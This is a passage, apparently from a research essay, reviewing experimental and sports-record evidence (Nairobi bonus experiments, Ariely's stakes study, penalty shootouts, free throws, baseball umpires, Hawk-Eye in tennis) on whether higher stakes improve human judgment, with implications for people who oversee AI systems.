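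The evidence on whether higher stakes reduce anchoring is mixed. In a meta-analysis of 56 studies that Yechiam discusses, the correlation between an arbitrary number and the price people put on a product was 0.31 when nothing depended on their answers and 0.16 when their answers fully counted. The Nairobi students showed no such improvement. But the meta-analysis compares different studies, and those that pay may differ in other ways from those that don't. Enke and colleagues assigned the two bonuses at random, so their comparison better isolates the effect of the payment, at least for questions of fact.

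Most of these experiments offered a bonus, but an overseer usually has more to lose than to gain. Yechiam cites a meta-analysis in which people worked more productively to avoid a loss than to earn a gain, by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.12 in field studies. The prospect of blame may therefore make people try harder than a bonus of the same value would. It is less clear whether blame also makes them more accurate. Yechiam knew of only one study, then unpublished, that had tested losses on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and it also found that losses had a larger effect than gains.

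### Correcting for unpublished failures

Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect if studies that found no effect are less likely to be published. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, tried to correct for this. They collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals, with outcomes including school grades, blood donations, games and work.

The correction relies on a pattern that selective publication creates. A small study measures an effect imprecisely, so its result is statistically significant only if the estimate is large. If researchers and journals prefer significant positive results, the imprecise studies in print will report larger effects than the precise ones. Cala and colleagues found this pattern, estimated what a perfectly precise study would report, and checked that estimate with several methods that make different assumptions.

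After the correction, financial incentives had zero or tiny effects in every kind of field experiment, but some effect remained in laboratory experiments. The partial correlation there was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For an experiment with two equal groups, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.14, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. The effects of roughly 0.2 on the Cognitive Reflection Test and the conjunction fallacy fall inside that range.

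Earlier meta-analyses by psychologists had reported larger effects, averaging 0.34 across 146 studies and 0.60 across 45 studies of cognitive tasks. According to Cala and colleagues, none of the psychologists' meta-analyses of pay and performance corrected for publication bias, so those figures are probably too high. Psychologists also disagree about whether pay improves the quality of work. An older meta-analysis cited by Bröder and colleagues found that pay increased how much people did but not how well they did it, while Yechiam cites three later ones in which pay improved both about equally.

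The analysis by Cala and colleagues justifies scepticism towards any single published study that reports a large benefit from higher pay. Their conclusion that the evidence contradicts standard economic models goes too far for the question of stakes and accuracy, because most of their estimates come from outside the laboratory and many of the outcomes, such as giving blood, don't involve getting an answer right.

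### Tasks that anyone could get right by counting

In the ball task that Dean and Neligh used, everyone knows the method, but higher pay raised accuracy only from 67% to 75%. If students in Nairobi failed because they didn't know how to solve the puzzles, higher pay should have helped much more in the ball task than it did in Nairobi.

The rewards in that experiment were small. Only one of a person's 200 answers counted for payment, so even at the highest reward a right answer was worth 19 cents on average. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, ran a similar task but paid for every right answer. They showed 600 people in the United States grids of 225 balls and asked whether most were orange or purple. The split was always 115 to 110. Half the participants earned 5 cents for each right answer and half earned $1.25. The better-paid group spent about 12 seconds longer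 on each grid and got 69% right, against 63% for the other group. They could have earned $25 for 20 grids by counting carefully, compared with an average of $12.50 by guessing, but most evidently thought the extra money wasn't worth the effort.

In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed several other experiments of this kind to test whether higher rewards make people take in more information or whether attention has a fixed limit that money can't raise. In one experiment, people looked at 24 shapes and judged whether more of them had seven sides or nine. In another, people saw seven sums and judged whether the number of correct ones was three or four.

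| Task | Increase in reward | Right answers, lowest and highest reward | Increase in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 225 balls | 25-fold | 63%, 69% | 21-fold |
| Seven- and nine-sided shapes | 32-fold | 63%, 68% | 28-fold |
| Checking sums | 19-fold | 83%, 84% | 17-fold |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, Nairobi | 100-fold | 38%, 48% | 84-fold |

Expected losses, which follow from the error rates, grow nearly as fast as the reward in every row. Participants who checked sums were already right more than 80% of the time for very little money, so they had less room to improve. The small rise in their accuracy could be chance. Rewards raised accuracy more on easier versions of the shape task than on harder ones.

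The reanalysis includes an experiment by Dewan and Neligh in which the same 81 people did two tasks for similar rewards. In the first, they had to say whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots. They were right about two-thirds as often for the lowest quarter of rewards as for the highest. In the second, they had to say whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, and higher rewards made no clear difference. Caplin and colleagues suggest that money helped only with the first task because people who doubt their count can count again, while looking at an angle for longer gives them no new way to check it.

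So people can fail to improve because they don't know how to find the right answer, which was mostly the problem in Nairobi, where they did make the effort. They can also fail because they don't make the effort, as often happened in the counting tasks, even when counting would have been worth it. Higher stakes should eventually overcome this second problem, because nearly everyone will count if paid enough. No experiment has offered a month's income for counting balls, but accuracy on such tasks could quite possibly approach 100% at that level of pay. This is a reason for an overseer to expect much more from high stakes when checking means following a known procedure, such as comparing two lists of payments, than when it means judging whether a plan looks safe.

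### Games and gambles

Some of the strongest responses to higher stakes come from games, in which the best choice depends on what other people do. Economists compare players' choices with an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Besides Smith and Walker's auctions, Enke and colleagues list three studies in which higher stakes brought play closer to equilibrium. But closeness to equilibrium is an awkward measure of accuracy, because an equilibrium choice is certain to be the best one only if the other players make theirs too. A player who departs from equilibrium may have correctly expected the others to depart from it too.

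Other experiments with games gave less encouraging results. In 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested a model in which every player follows the logit rule and expects the others to do the same. They used two-player games similar to matching pennies, in which each player tries to be unpredictable. If players' precision is fixed, multiplying all the payoffs should have the same effect as making everyone more precise, and should change how often players make each choice in a predictable way. The players' choices gave little support to this prediction. The model fitted better when the researchers allowed some players to be more precise than others, as the large differences between individuals in the ball task would also suggest.

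When a choice depends on taste, higher stakes can change it without making it better or worse. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) returned to the Nairobi laboratory to study the Allais paradox, using the pair of choices that Harrison had used. In the first, students chose between 100 shillings for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of 100, a 10% chance of 500 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they chose between an 11% chance of 100 shillings and a 10% chance of 500. Under standard theory, a student should take the safer option in both choices or in neither.

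Each student with real money at stake made only one of the choices, so Gneezy and colleagues measured departures from the theory by comparing groups. At low stakes, 14.8% of students given the first choice took the safer option, compared with 5.1% of those given the second, a gap of about 10 percentage points. When all the prizes were multiplied by 100, the figures rose to 56.0% and 31.8%, a gap of 24 points. People in Harrison's small groups had broken the rule less often when real money replaced imaginary money, but in Nairobi, where the money was real at both levels, higher stakes made the departures much larger.

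The higher stakes made these students much more cautious, but that doesn't mean they reasoned worse. Someone offered 10,000 shillings for certain, most of a month's income, may have good reason to refuse even a 1% risk of ending up with nothing. An overseer who reacts the same way will shift their decision threshold without necessarily getting better at telling good cases from bad ones.

Gneezy and colleagues also asked other students to imagine that the large prizes were real. These students generally chose more like those playing for large real prizes than students playing for small ones did. But in the second choice, 17.0% of those with imaginary prizes took the safer option, compared with 31.8% of those with large real prizes. People predicting their own behavior in a serious case may underestimate how cautious they would be.

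### What people expect higher stakes to do

Before publishing their results, Enke and colleagues asked 68 people to predict them: 45 researchers in experimental economics and 23 Harvard students who had studied the subject. The forecasters knew how well the Nairobi students had done without a bonus, and the best forecaster would win $100. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus, and by another 25% when the bonus grew a hundredfold.

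The forecasters were right that the errors wouldn't disappear, but they were far too optimistic about most of the tasks. More than half of their predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high. They did worst on anchoring and on the abstract versions of the base-rate and card problems, where the large bonus hadn't improved students' answers. They came much closer on time spent, predicting that students would take 40% to 60% longer with the large bonus, when the actual increase was 39%. They seem to have understood quite well how hard people would try, but wrongly assumed that the extra effort would produce right answers.

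People without that training make more varied mistakes. After their first experiment, Dasaratha and He asked 393 new participants to estimate how accurate the earlier ones had been at each rate of pay. On average, they thought the higher pay had added 5.7 percentage points, very close to the true 6.0. But only 55% thought the better-paid group had been more accurate, while 19% expected no difference and 25% thought it had been less accurate. Some of this disagreement may be due to carelessness, since each person gave the two estimates at different points in a long session.

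The confusion also appeared when people had to use the information. Dasaratha and He told participants that a well-paid person and a poorly paid person had given opposite answers about the same coin toss, which had determined the majority colour in both their grids. Asked how likely each answer was to be right, participants trusted the well-paid person more in only 42% of cases. Those who did well on the ball task were more likely to understand that higher pay had made others more accurate.

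In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. People offered more as the reward for accuracy rose, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood how hard it was for them to pay attention. Experience and feedback didn't necessarily correct this misjudgment.

Similar misjudgements could weaken a system in which people check one after another. In another part of Dasaratha and He's study, participants examined a grid knowing they would see an earlier person's answer before making their final choice. People who expect help from a less reliable partner have more reason to look carefully. Yet participants whose partner had earned 5 cents per right answer were no more accurate in their first guesses than those whose partner had earned $1.25, and they spent less time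 looking at the grid.

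## Experiments and sports records of people doing worse under pressure

In most of the experiments so far, higher pay helped a little or made no difference. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known experiment with very large rewards, in which people who stood to earn the most did much worse. The experiment studied what psychologists call choking under pressure, when people perform below their usual level because they badly want to do well.

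### Six games in rural India

In late 2002, 87 residents of a rural town in India each played six games. They had 5.6 years of schooling on average, and about a quarter had none. Ariely and colleagues randomly assigned each person a maximum payment of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. The highest payment was about four-fifths of the 495 rupees that people in rural India spent in an average month. Players earned the full amount if they reached a "very good" score, half for a "good" one, and nothing otherwise.

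The table gives the average share of the maximum payment that players earned.

| Game | What players had to do | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | Fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame within four minutes | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| Simon | Repeat a sequence of coloured lights | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| Digit recall | Repeat the last three digits of a list that stopped without warning | 54% | 55% | 40% |
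| Labyrinth | Tilt a board to steer a steel ball past holes | 43% | 27% | 16% |
| Dart Ball | Throw tennis balls at a target | 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Roll-Up | Move two rods so that a ball drops into the furthest slot | 23% | 22% | 10% |

Across all six games, players earned 35% of the maximum at the lowest rate, 37% at the middle rate and 19.5% at the highest. They reached the "very good" score in about a quarter of games at the lowest rate and 6% at the highest. Between those two rates, the maximum payment rose 100-fold, while the money that players failed to earn rose about 125-fold, from 2.6 to 322 rupees per game. The expected loss therefore grew faster than the stakes, whereas in the Nairobi experiment it grew a little more slowly.

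Ariely and colleagues expected high pay to hurt performance in games of movement and creativity, but not in Simon and digit recall, which mainly require concentration. Players did worse in those two as well. But each group had only about 29 people, too few to show reliably in which games high pay hurt performance most. The highest-paid group earned a clearly smaller share than the other two groups combined only in Packing Quarters, Simon and Labyrinth. In Dart Ball, it did slightly better than the lowest-paid group.

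### Two experiments with American students

Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two four-minute tasks. In one, students searched grids of 12 numbers for the two in each grid that added up to 10. In the other, they pressed two keys alternately as fast as they could. Everyone did both tasks without pay, then once for up to $30 per task and once for up to $300, in random order.

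With more money at stake, the students did better at pressing keys and worse at adding. Key-pressing is the main exception to the harmful effect of high pay in these experiments, which Ariely and colleagues attribute to the task requiring only physical effort. The result for adding is less certain, because the 2005 working paper reports a significant fall in the share of the maximum that students earned but only a marginal fall in the share of students who solved enough grids to earn anything. Its statistical tests also appear to treat the 96 paid results as coming from 96 different people, when 24 students produced four each, so the significance levels are unreliable.

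The last experiment varied whether people were watched and kept the pay the same. At the University of Chicago, 39 students solved anagrams for 33 cents per anagram, sometimes privately and sometimes standing in front of the group. They had a minute for each set of three, and solved an average of 1.16 per set in private and 0.67 in public, with no sign of a difference between men and women. The stakes were mostly embarrassment, which an overseer may also feel when a manager is waiting for an answer.

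### A replication, and questions about other data

In *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, Macera (2025) repeated the adding task with 293 students in Chile. The high payment was ten times the low one, and a student could earn up to about $300, roughly a month's pay for a part-time research assistant. Among the 144 students who had little practice and hadn't known what the task would be, average scores fell from 6.2 grids at low pay to 5.8 at high pay. This 6% fall could be due to chance, because the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 14% to a rise of 3%. They therefore neither confirm the MIT result nor rule out a modest version of it.

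Two other groups did better when the pay was high. Students who had up to 20 minutes to practise solved 9% more grids at high pay than at low pay. Students who answered a flyer asking "Are you fast at adding up numbers?" solved 12% more. Macera suggests that employers can avoid much of the harm through ordinary hiring and training.

Macera also stresses how much individuals differed. In the unpractised group, 50% did worse at high pay and 40% did better. Some of that difference is bound to be luck, because anyone's score varies from one four-minute round to the next. But practice cut the share who did worse to 31%, which is harder to explain by luck.

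Researchers have questioned the data in some of Ariely's other work. In September 2026 a journal retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, had found implausibly large effects and duplicated results, and concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made it up. Ariely has said that the data can't be trusted and that it will take time to work out what happened. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), this was Ariely's second retraction, and journals have published expressions of concern about two more of his papers.

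The paper on large stakes is not among those four, and three other researchers worked on it. Problems in the others don't show that anything is wrong with it. But the Indian result still deserves caution because it is a very large effect from a small sample. The published figures imply that the highest-paid group performed about one standard deviation below the other two. Macera's larger study, which used a different task and relatively smaller rewards, found no effect close to that size.

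### Penalty kicks

Sports records offer much larger samples, and the players are skilled and care about the result. In football (soccer), a penalty is a single shot with only the goalkeeper to beat. Referees award penalties for certain fouls during a match. If a knockout match ends level, the teams take turns at penalties in a shootout, which usually starts with five kicks per team, each taken by a different player.

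*Penalty shootouts are tough, but the alternating order is fair* (Vollmer, Schoch and Brandes, 2023) compared about 32,000 penalties taken during matches with about 19,000 taken in shootouts, from eleven seasons of men's football in Europe. Players scored 82% of the penalties during matches and 75% of those in shootouts, so the failure rate was about two-fifths higher in shootouts.

In shootouts, misses rose by about five percentage points and saves by about two, so kickers weren't simply aiming closer to the posts. That would make the ball more likely to miss the goal but harder to save, much as shifting a reviewer's threshold makes one kind of error more common and the other less. Goalkeepers might also unsettle kickers into missing, but Vollmer and colleagues found that, during matches, the goalkeepers who saved the most penalties didn't also face more misses.

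Much of the drop could still come from who takes the kicks. During a match, a team can give every penalty to its best kicker, but a shootout requires several players to take one. The 51 most frequent penalty takers scored 85% of the time, while everyone else scored 79%. This gap overstates the difference in skill, because the regular takers kick mostly during matches, when scoring is more common. Even so, some shootout kickers are probably weaker than the regular takers.

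The mix of teams also changes. Vollmer and colleagues suspect that stronger teams win more penalties during cup matches, whereas in a shootout both teams take about the same number of kicks. This may partly explain why the gap grows to more than nine points when they count only cup competitions. Shootouts also come at the end of a long match, when players are tired. The seven-point drop therefore combines the effects of pressure, selection and fatigue, which a comparison of averages can't separate.

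Comparisons within shootouts avoid some of these problems. The team that kicks second is more often behind, so its players should be under more pressure. If that pressure made them miss more often, the team kicking first would win more than half of all shootouts. Several earlier studies had found an advantage for the team kicking first, but Vollmer and colleagues found none in more than 1,500 shootouts. The extra pressure of kicking second therefore seems to do little harm, although both teams might still score less often than in a calmer setting.

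In *The role of performance pressure during shootouts in soccer*, Van Hemert and Van Der Kamp (2025) repeated three well-known studies with three times as much data and confirmed that a penalty kick's success depends on the level of the tournament, the round of the shootout, and whether the kick could win or lose the match. According to Science News Explores' *How not to choke when performing under pressure*, players score most often when a goal would win the shootout and least often when a miss would lose it.

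The size of the stakes can't easily explain that last difference. Suppose that each team has scored all of its first four kicks and the first team has just taken its fifth. If the first team missed, the second team wins the match by scoring, and if it misses, the teams are level and each has about an even chance. If the first team scored, the second team has to score to draw level, and it loses the match if it misses. In both cases, scoring instead of missing raises the second team's chance of winning by about 50 percentage points. If players really do worse in the second case, the likely reason is fear of being the one who loses the match. Another possible explanation is that teams facing defeat tend to have weaker kickers.

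### Free throws

Free throws in basketball allow a fairer comparison. The player shoots from a fixed spot with no one trying to block the shot, and many players take hundreds in a season. Ariely and colleagues cite Dandy, Brewer and Tottman (2001), who found that elite Australian players made a smaller share of their free throws in games than in training. But games differ from training in many ways besides pressure, including how tired the players are.

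A better test is to compare shots within games. In *Performance Under Pressure in the NBA*, Cao, Price and Stone (2011) found that players in the main American professional league shot 5 to 10 percentage points worse than normal in the final seconds of very close games, although not when the score was tied. Toma (2017), in *Missed Shots at the Free-Throw Line*, used more than two million shots from college and professional games. He found a smaller drop in the last 30 seconds of close games, about three percentage points for men in the NBA and two for men in college basketball.

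Selection also affects who shoots at the end of close games. A team that is slightly behind often fouls on purpose to stop the clock, and it prefers to foul a poor shooter. The team in front tries to keep its best shooters on the court. Researchers can account for this by comparing each player's shooting with that player's usual record. Fatigue is a less convincing explanation here than for shootouts, because players are also tired at the end of one-sided games.

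If a player normally misses 25% of their free throws, a drop of three percentage points in accuracy raises that to 28%, a small increase that comes when each miss matters most.

### Is choking rare among professionals?

People who choke badly may never become professionals, or may leave soon after. Those who stay get a lot of practice, including in important matches. Macera's results fit this argument, since both practice and self-selection turned a possible decline into an improvement. Baseball umpires become more accurate at key moments, and their decisions are more like an overseer's work than a penalty kick is.

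In the sports figures, too, the average effect of pressure is at most small. Professional footballers still score three-quarters of their penalties in shootouts, and part of the drop from 82% has other causes. Van Hemert and Van Der Kamp found that all their measures of the situation and the player combined barely predicted whether a kick would go in. An earlier study had reported that famous players did worse, perhaps because they had more reputation to lose, but the larger dataset didn't support this.

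However, a small effect can still be common. The free-throw studies found a drop among some of the best players in the world, and Toma's estimate was no smaller for professionals than for college players. An average drop of three percentage points could mean that nearly everyone gets slightly worse or that a few people get much worse.

Applying results about professional athletes to people who check AI systems is also risky. Everyone can see when a player fails in an important match, and clubs drop players who do so repeatedly. An organisation may employ a reviewer for years without finding out how they decide under pressure, because serious cases are rare and a wrong approval may go unnoticed.

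### From games to reading and judging

People seem most likely to choke when they have one attempt, little time or an audience. Choking can affect practised movements such as free throws, and mental tasks such as recalling digits or adding numbers under a time limit. The key-pressing results suggest that simple physical effort is much less vulnerable.

High rewards may also make it harder to notice an unusual solution. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment by McGraw and McCullers (1979) in which people who had got used to one way of solving a problem were slower to abandon it when they were paid. An overseer could similarly check an AI system's work ever more carefully for familiar faults and miss an unfamiliar one. But the evidence is mixed, because the large bonus in Nairobi helped students reject the tempting wrong answers in the Cognitive Reflection Test.

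The Nairobi experiment is the best evidence on whether pressure makes people worse at reading and reasoning, because the reward was about as large relative to income as in the experiment in rural India. Enke and colleagues found no significant decline on any of their tasks. The students could take extra time over a question, whereas players in India had a limited number of attempts or a few minutes. Time may not be the whole explanation for the different results, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the participants' education.

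In a study Macera mentions, Schlosser, Neeman and Attali compared people's scores on the real GRE, an American graduate school admission test, with their scores when they volunteered to retake it with nothing at stake. About a quarter did better the second time, though chance and practice could explain some of those gains. The rest did no better without the pressure, even though the real test has strict time limits.

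An engineer who reviews an AI system's code before a release usually has more freedom than any of these participants. They can reread the code, write down intermediate steps, run tests and come back the next day. There is little reason to expect high stakes to make them do worse under those conditions, although they may still lack the skill to find the fault. The risk is greater for an engineer who has a minute to decide whether to stop an AI agent that is changing a live system, while colleagues watch and they have to keep several possible causes in mind.

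## Records of umpires, contestants, courts and doctors

Baseball umpires make the same kind of decision repeatedly, some of their decisions matter far more than others, and cameras show which ones were correct. Researchers can therefore use millions of decisions to study how experienced professionals respond to higher stakes, whereas many laboratory experiments have only a few dozen participants.

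When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire has to judge whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate that reaches roughly from the batter's knees to the chest. If so, the pitch is a strike, and if not, it is a "ball". A batter is out after three strikes and walks to first base after four balls. The count is the running total, with balls listed first, so 0-2 means no balls and two strikes.

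### Three million calls

Baseball umpires make fewer errors on more important calls, according to *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* (Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues, *The Economic Journal*, 2025). The researchers used more than three million calls by 127 Major League Baseball umpires between 2008 and 2018. They measured the stakes by leverage, the difference between the home team's chance of winning if the umpire calls a strike and its chance if the umpire calls a ball. They estimated those chances by simulating five million games, based on how often each game situation led to each of the others in real games.

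The average call changed the chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points. The most important 1% of calls changed it by about 8 points or more. NBER's *Among Umpires, Calls Improve When the Stakes Are High* (2021) gives an example of such a call, with the batting team three runs behind in the ninth inning (normally the last), runners on every base, nobody out and a count of 0-2.

The working paper that preceded the article, Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021), mixes percentages with percentage points, so its figures for the size of the improvement need some care. The table compares the effects the paper states with those that follow from its regression results. Each row gives the effect of a rise of one standard deviation. The last two rows refer to other calls in the same half-inning, which is one team's turn to bat.

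| What rises | Stated change in right calls | Change implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage of the current call | +0.61% | +0.61 percentage points |
| Total leverage of earlier pitches | −0.32% | −0.41 percentage points |
| Expected leverage of later pitches | −0.49% | −0.49 percentage points |

Umpires got 84% of calls right, so a gain of 0.61 percentage points means about six fewer errors per thousand calls. A typical umpire makes about 120 calls in a game and gets 19 of them wrong. If every call became one standard deviation more important, the umpire would get less than one more call right per game. Archsmith and colleagues point out that this gain would lift the median umpire to the 73rd percentile, but that is because umpires differ so little from one another.

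The gain in accuracy is also small compared with the rise in the stakes. Archsmith and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly linearly with leverage. If that trend holds for the most important calls, the error rate falls from about 16% on an average call to about 13.5% on a call worth 8 points. The stakes on that call are nearly six times as high, so the expected loss is still nearly five times as high.

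Leverage made the least difference in the ninth inning, when calls often matter most. Its estimated effect there was less than a third as large as in the third inning. Archsmith and colleagues suggest that umpires may be too tired by then to refocus. Or accuracy may level off at very high stakes, which are more common in the ninth inning. Umpires got 83.6% of calls right in the ninth inning and 84.2% in the first, although the average call in the ninth mattered slightly more.

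### Why umpires are a favourable case

Umpires have most of the advantages that laboratory subjects lacked. According to Archsmith and colleagues, umpires attend specialised schools and work for seven to ten years before reaching the major league, where an experienced umpire earns about $350,000 a year. The league tracks their performance and gives the best umpires extra work after the regular season. *Umpire Analytics* describes video simulations, adapted from fighter pilot training, that let umpires practise their calls.

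Umpires can also see what is at stake, because they know the score, the count and where the runners are. In Maryland Today's *MLB Umpires Save Energy for the Hard Calls*, Archsmith says that nobody gives umpires much trouble over a routine call, but that people care a great deal about a mistake with the bases loaded and a full count. Umpires therefore have a personal reason to get the calls that matter most to the teams right. Someone overseeing an AI may not know how much depends on a decision, and may not have more at stake personally when the decision matters more.

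Umpires, though, have less room to improve than an overseer who has time to check again, because they see each pitch only once, for less than half a second. Most of their errors are on pitches near the edge of the zone, where concentrating harder may not make the ball's position any clearer. The cameras are accurate to about an inch (Binder, 2025, *Get Your Head in the Game, Ump!*), so some of the recorded errors on very close pitches may have been correct calls.

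### Saving attention and running out of it

Archsmith and colleagues also found that umpires made more errors after a run of important pitches in the same half-inning, and when they could expect important pitches later in that half-inning. The researchers conclude that umpires have a limited supply of attention, which they use on the calls that matter and conserve when they expect to need it later.

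A short rest seems to restore the budget. Umpires get a break of about two minutes between half-innings, and the importance of pitches in earlier innings had almost no effect on their accuracy in later ones. Other research that Archsmith and colleagues cite is mostly consistent with this. Danish children did worse on tests later in the day, but a break of about twenty minutes restored their scores. Doctors found fewer polyps in colonoscopies as the day went on, but a study of emergency departments found no such decline.

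The evidence that important calls are especially tiring is weaker. The measure of past leverage is a running total, so it rises with every pitch, important or not. An umpire with a high total has often made many calls, and may be tired for that reason alone. The psychological theory closest to a budget of attention, ego depletion, is also in doubt. It holds that self-control draws on a limited store, but when Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated a standard experiment in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found an effect close to zero.

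The results for individual umpires give some support to the idea of a budget. Umpires who improved most on important calls also tended to worsen most on the calls before and after them. This pattern could partly be a statistical artefact, because important calls tend to come close together, which makes their effects hard to separate for a single umpire.

If attention works this way, people do better on important calls partly by attending less to other calls and doing worse on them. That can be sensible, since the errors shift to calls where they do less harm, but only when people can tell in advance which decisions are important. An overseer who saves attention for requests that look serious will have less left for a dangerous request that looks routine.

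### Umpires and the call that ends a turn

Archsmith and colleagues count right and wrong calls together, so their main result doesn't show whether umpires got better at telling strikes from balls or moved the threshold between them. An earlier study, *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?* (Green and Daniels, 2014), shows that the threshold moves a great deal. It covers more than a million calls from 2009 to 2011. Umpires call borderline pitches strikes half the time in an ordinary count, but they did so only 31% of the time when the batter already had two strikes, and 58% of the time when the batter had three balls. In both cases, they were less likely to make the call that would end the batter's turn.

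Green and Daniels estimated how sure umpires had to be before they made the decisive call. In their model, an umpire gains 1 from a correct call, loses *s* from wrongly calling a strike and loses *b* from wrongly calling a ball. If *p* is the probability that the pitch is a strike, calling a strike is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*s* on average, and calling a ball is worth (1 − *p*) − *pb*. The two are equal when:

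*p* = (1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *b*)

If both errors are equally bad, the umpire should call a strike whenever the pitch is more than 50% likely to be one. The average umpire had to be 64% sure before calling a third strike. In the model, wrongly calling a third strike is therefore about 1.8 times as bad for the umpire as wrongly calling a ball (0.64 / 0.36). Even the least biased umpire had to be 55% sure.

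The obvious explanation is that umpires don't want to be responsible for the result. Green says in Vedantam's *Fear Of Blowing Big Calls May Affect How Umpires Do Their Jobs* that an unsure umpire may keep things as they are to avoid public criticism. Vedantam also reports that the bias was greater in games with larger television audiences.

But umpires may shift the threshold for a better reason. Guy Molyneux pointed out in Baseball Prospectus that the umpire's best guess about a close pitch should depend on the count. At 0-2, a batter who lets a strike go by is out, so batters swing at anything close. Pitchers know this and throw outside the zone. Only 9% of the pitches that umpires have to call at 0-2 are strikes, compared with 44% at 0-0. So if a pitch looks as much like a strike as a ball, "ball" is a slightly better guess at 0-0 and a much better one at 0-2.

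Molyneux's published figures for 2010 to 2015 are enough to calculate *d′*, which measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart. The table gives four of the twelve counts.

| Count | Called pitches that are strikes | Real strikes called correctly | Real balls called correctly | All calls correct | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 44% | 87% | 85% | 86% | 2.2 |
| 0-2 | 9% | 63% | 97% | 94% | 2.2 |
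| 3-0 | 58% | 93% | 77% | 87% | 2.2 |
| 3-2 | 20% | 72% | 93% | 89% | 2.1 |

Umpires get a much larger share of calls right at 0-2 than at 0-0, but they tell strikes from balls about equally well at both counts. Their *d′*, a measure of that ability, is between 2.0 and 2.2 in all twelve counts. The measure is imperfect here because some counts may have more pitches near the edge of the zone. Still, there is no sign that umpires see the ball better at 3-2, when either call ends the batter's turn. Their overall accuracy rises mainly because they adjust to what pitchers are likely to throw. Molyneux estimated that if they applied the 0-0 threshold at 0-2, they would get about 85% of calls right instead of 94%.

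This explanation fits several details better than a fear of decisive calls does. Umpires also call fewer strikes at 0-1, when no call can end the batter's turn, and the third ball affects their calls no more than the first or second does. They shifted further when they had to call a pitch at once, as they would if they relied more on expectations when they had less time to think about what they saw. Green himself later gave a similar explanation in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton.

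The larger bias in front of larger audiences is harder to explain as adjustment to the likely pitch, because an audience shouldn't much change where pitchers throw. Umpires may therefore mostly adjust to the likely pitch but sometimes avoid blame. Their threshold for calling a strike certainly moves, but it is less clear how much of this is due to the stakes.

The count also complicates the finding that umpires pay more attention to important calls. A called strike at 0-2 ends the batter's turn, so it usually matters more than one at 0-0, but calls at 0-2 are also easier to get right. With two strikes, umpires are right 89% to 94% of the time, depending on the number of balls. Archsmith and colleagues deliberately didn't control for the count, because it helps determine leverage. Controlling for the speed, spin and type of pitch made little difference to their result, but those controls don't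 capture how many of the pitches in each count are strikes. Some, possibly all, of the 0.61-point gain could therefore come from easier calls. Comparing calls at the same count and location in close and one-sided games would better test whether umpires pay more attention when the stakes are higher.

### Tennis officials and public correction

Tennis provides a cleaner example of a threshold that moves when errors have worse consequences for the person deciding. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, show the crowd where the ball had landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' original calls in 109 men's matches before the change with those in 589 matches after it. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where the balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers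 could check the calls from both periods.

Once Hawk-Eye could overturn calls, wrongly calling a ball out became a more awkward mistake than wrongly calling it in. Correcting a wrong "in" call usually decided the point, but a wrong "out" call had already stopped play. The umpire then had to decide whether to replay the point or award it to one of the players, which could start another argument.

Officials responded by calling more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. For all balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 points lower under review, but that difference could be due to chance, so any gain in overall accuracy was small at most.

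The tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random, so other changes could have contributed. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. But officials also adjusted during matches. They called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye publicly overturned an "out" call and, to a lesser extent, fewer in after it overturned an "in" call.

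There was no evidence that officials became careless because a machine might correct them. They may even have become slightly more accurate on shots other than serves, though the evidence for this is weak. Those shots travel more slowly than serves, so closer attention would plausibly help most there.

Whether such a shift is good depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Almog and colleagues calculate that the officials' response makes the review system more valuable if both kinds of uncorrected error are equally bad, but less valuable if an uncorrected wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as an uncorrected wrong "out" call.

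Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. Players can challenge a call and cameras make the final decision, so umpires receive an official correction only on the calls that players contest, according to *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026). Early studies cited by Almog and colleagues suggest that umpires' thresholds shift in response to challenges in baseball too. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* also mentions research that found umpires' perception became more precise over several seasons, although their biases remained. This suggests that years of practice with measured results can improve discrimination, which neither pressure on a single call nor the threat of correction has clearly done.

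### Pitchers choosing what to throw

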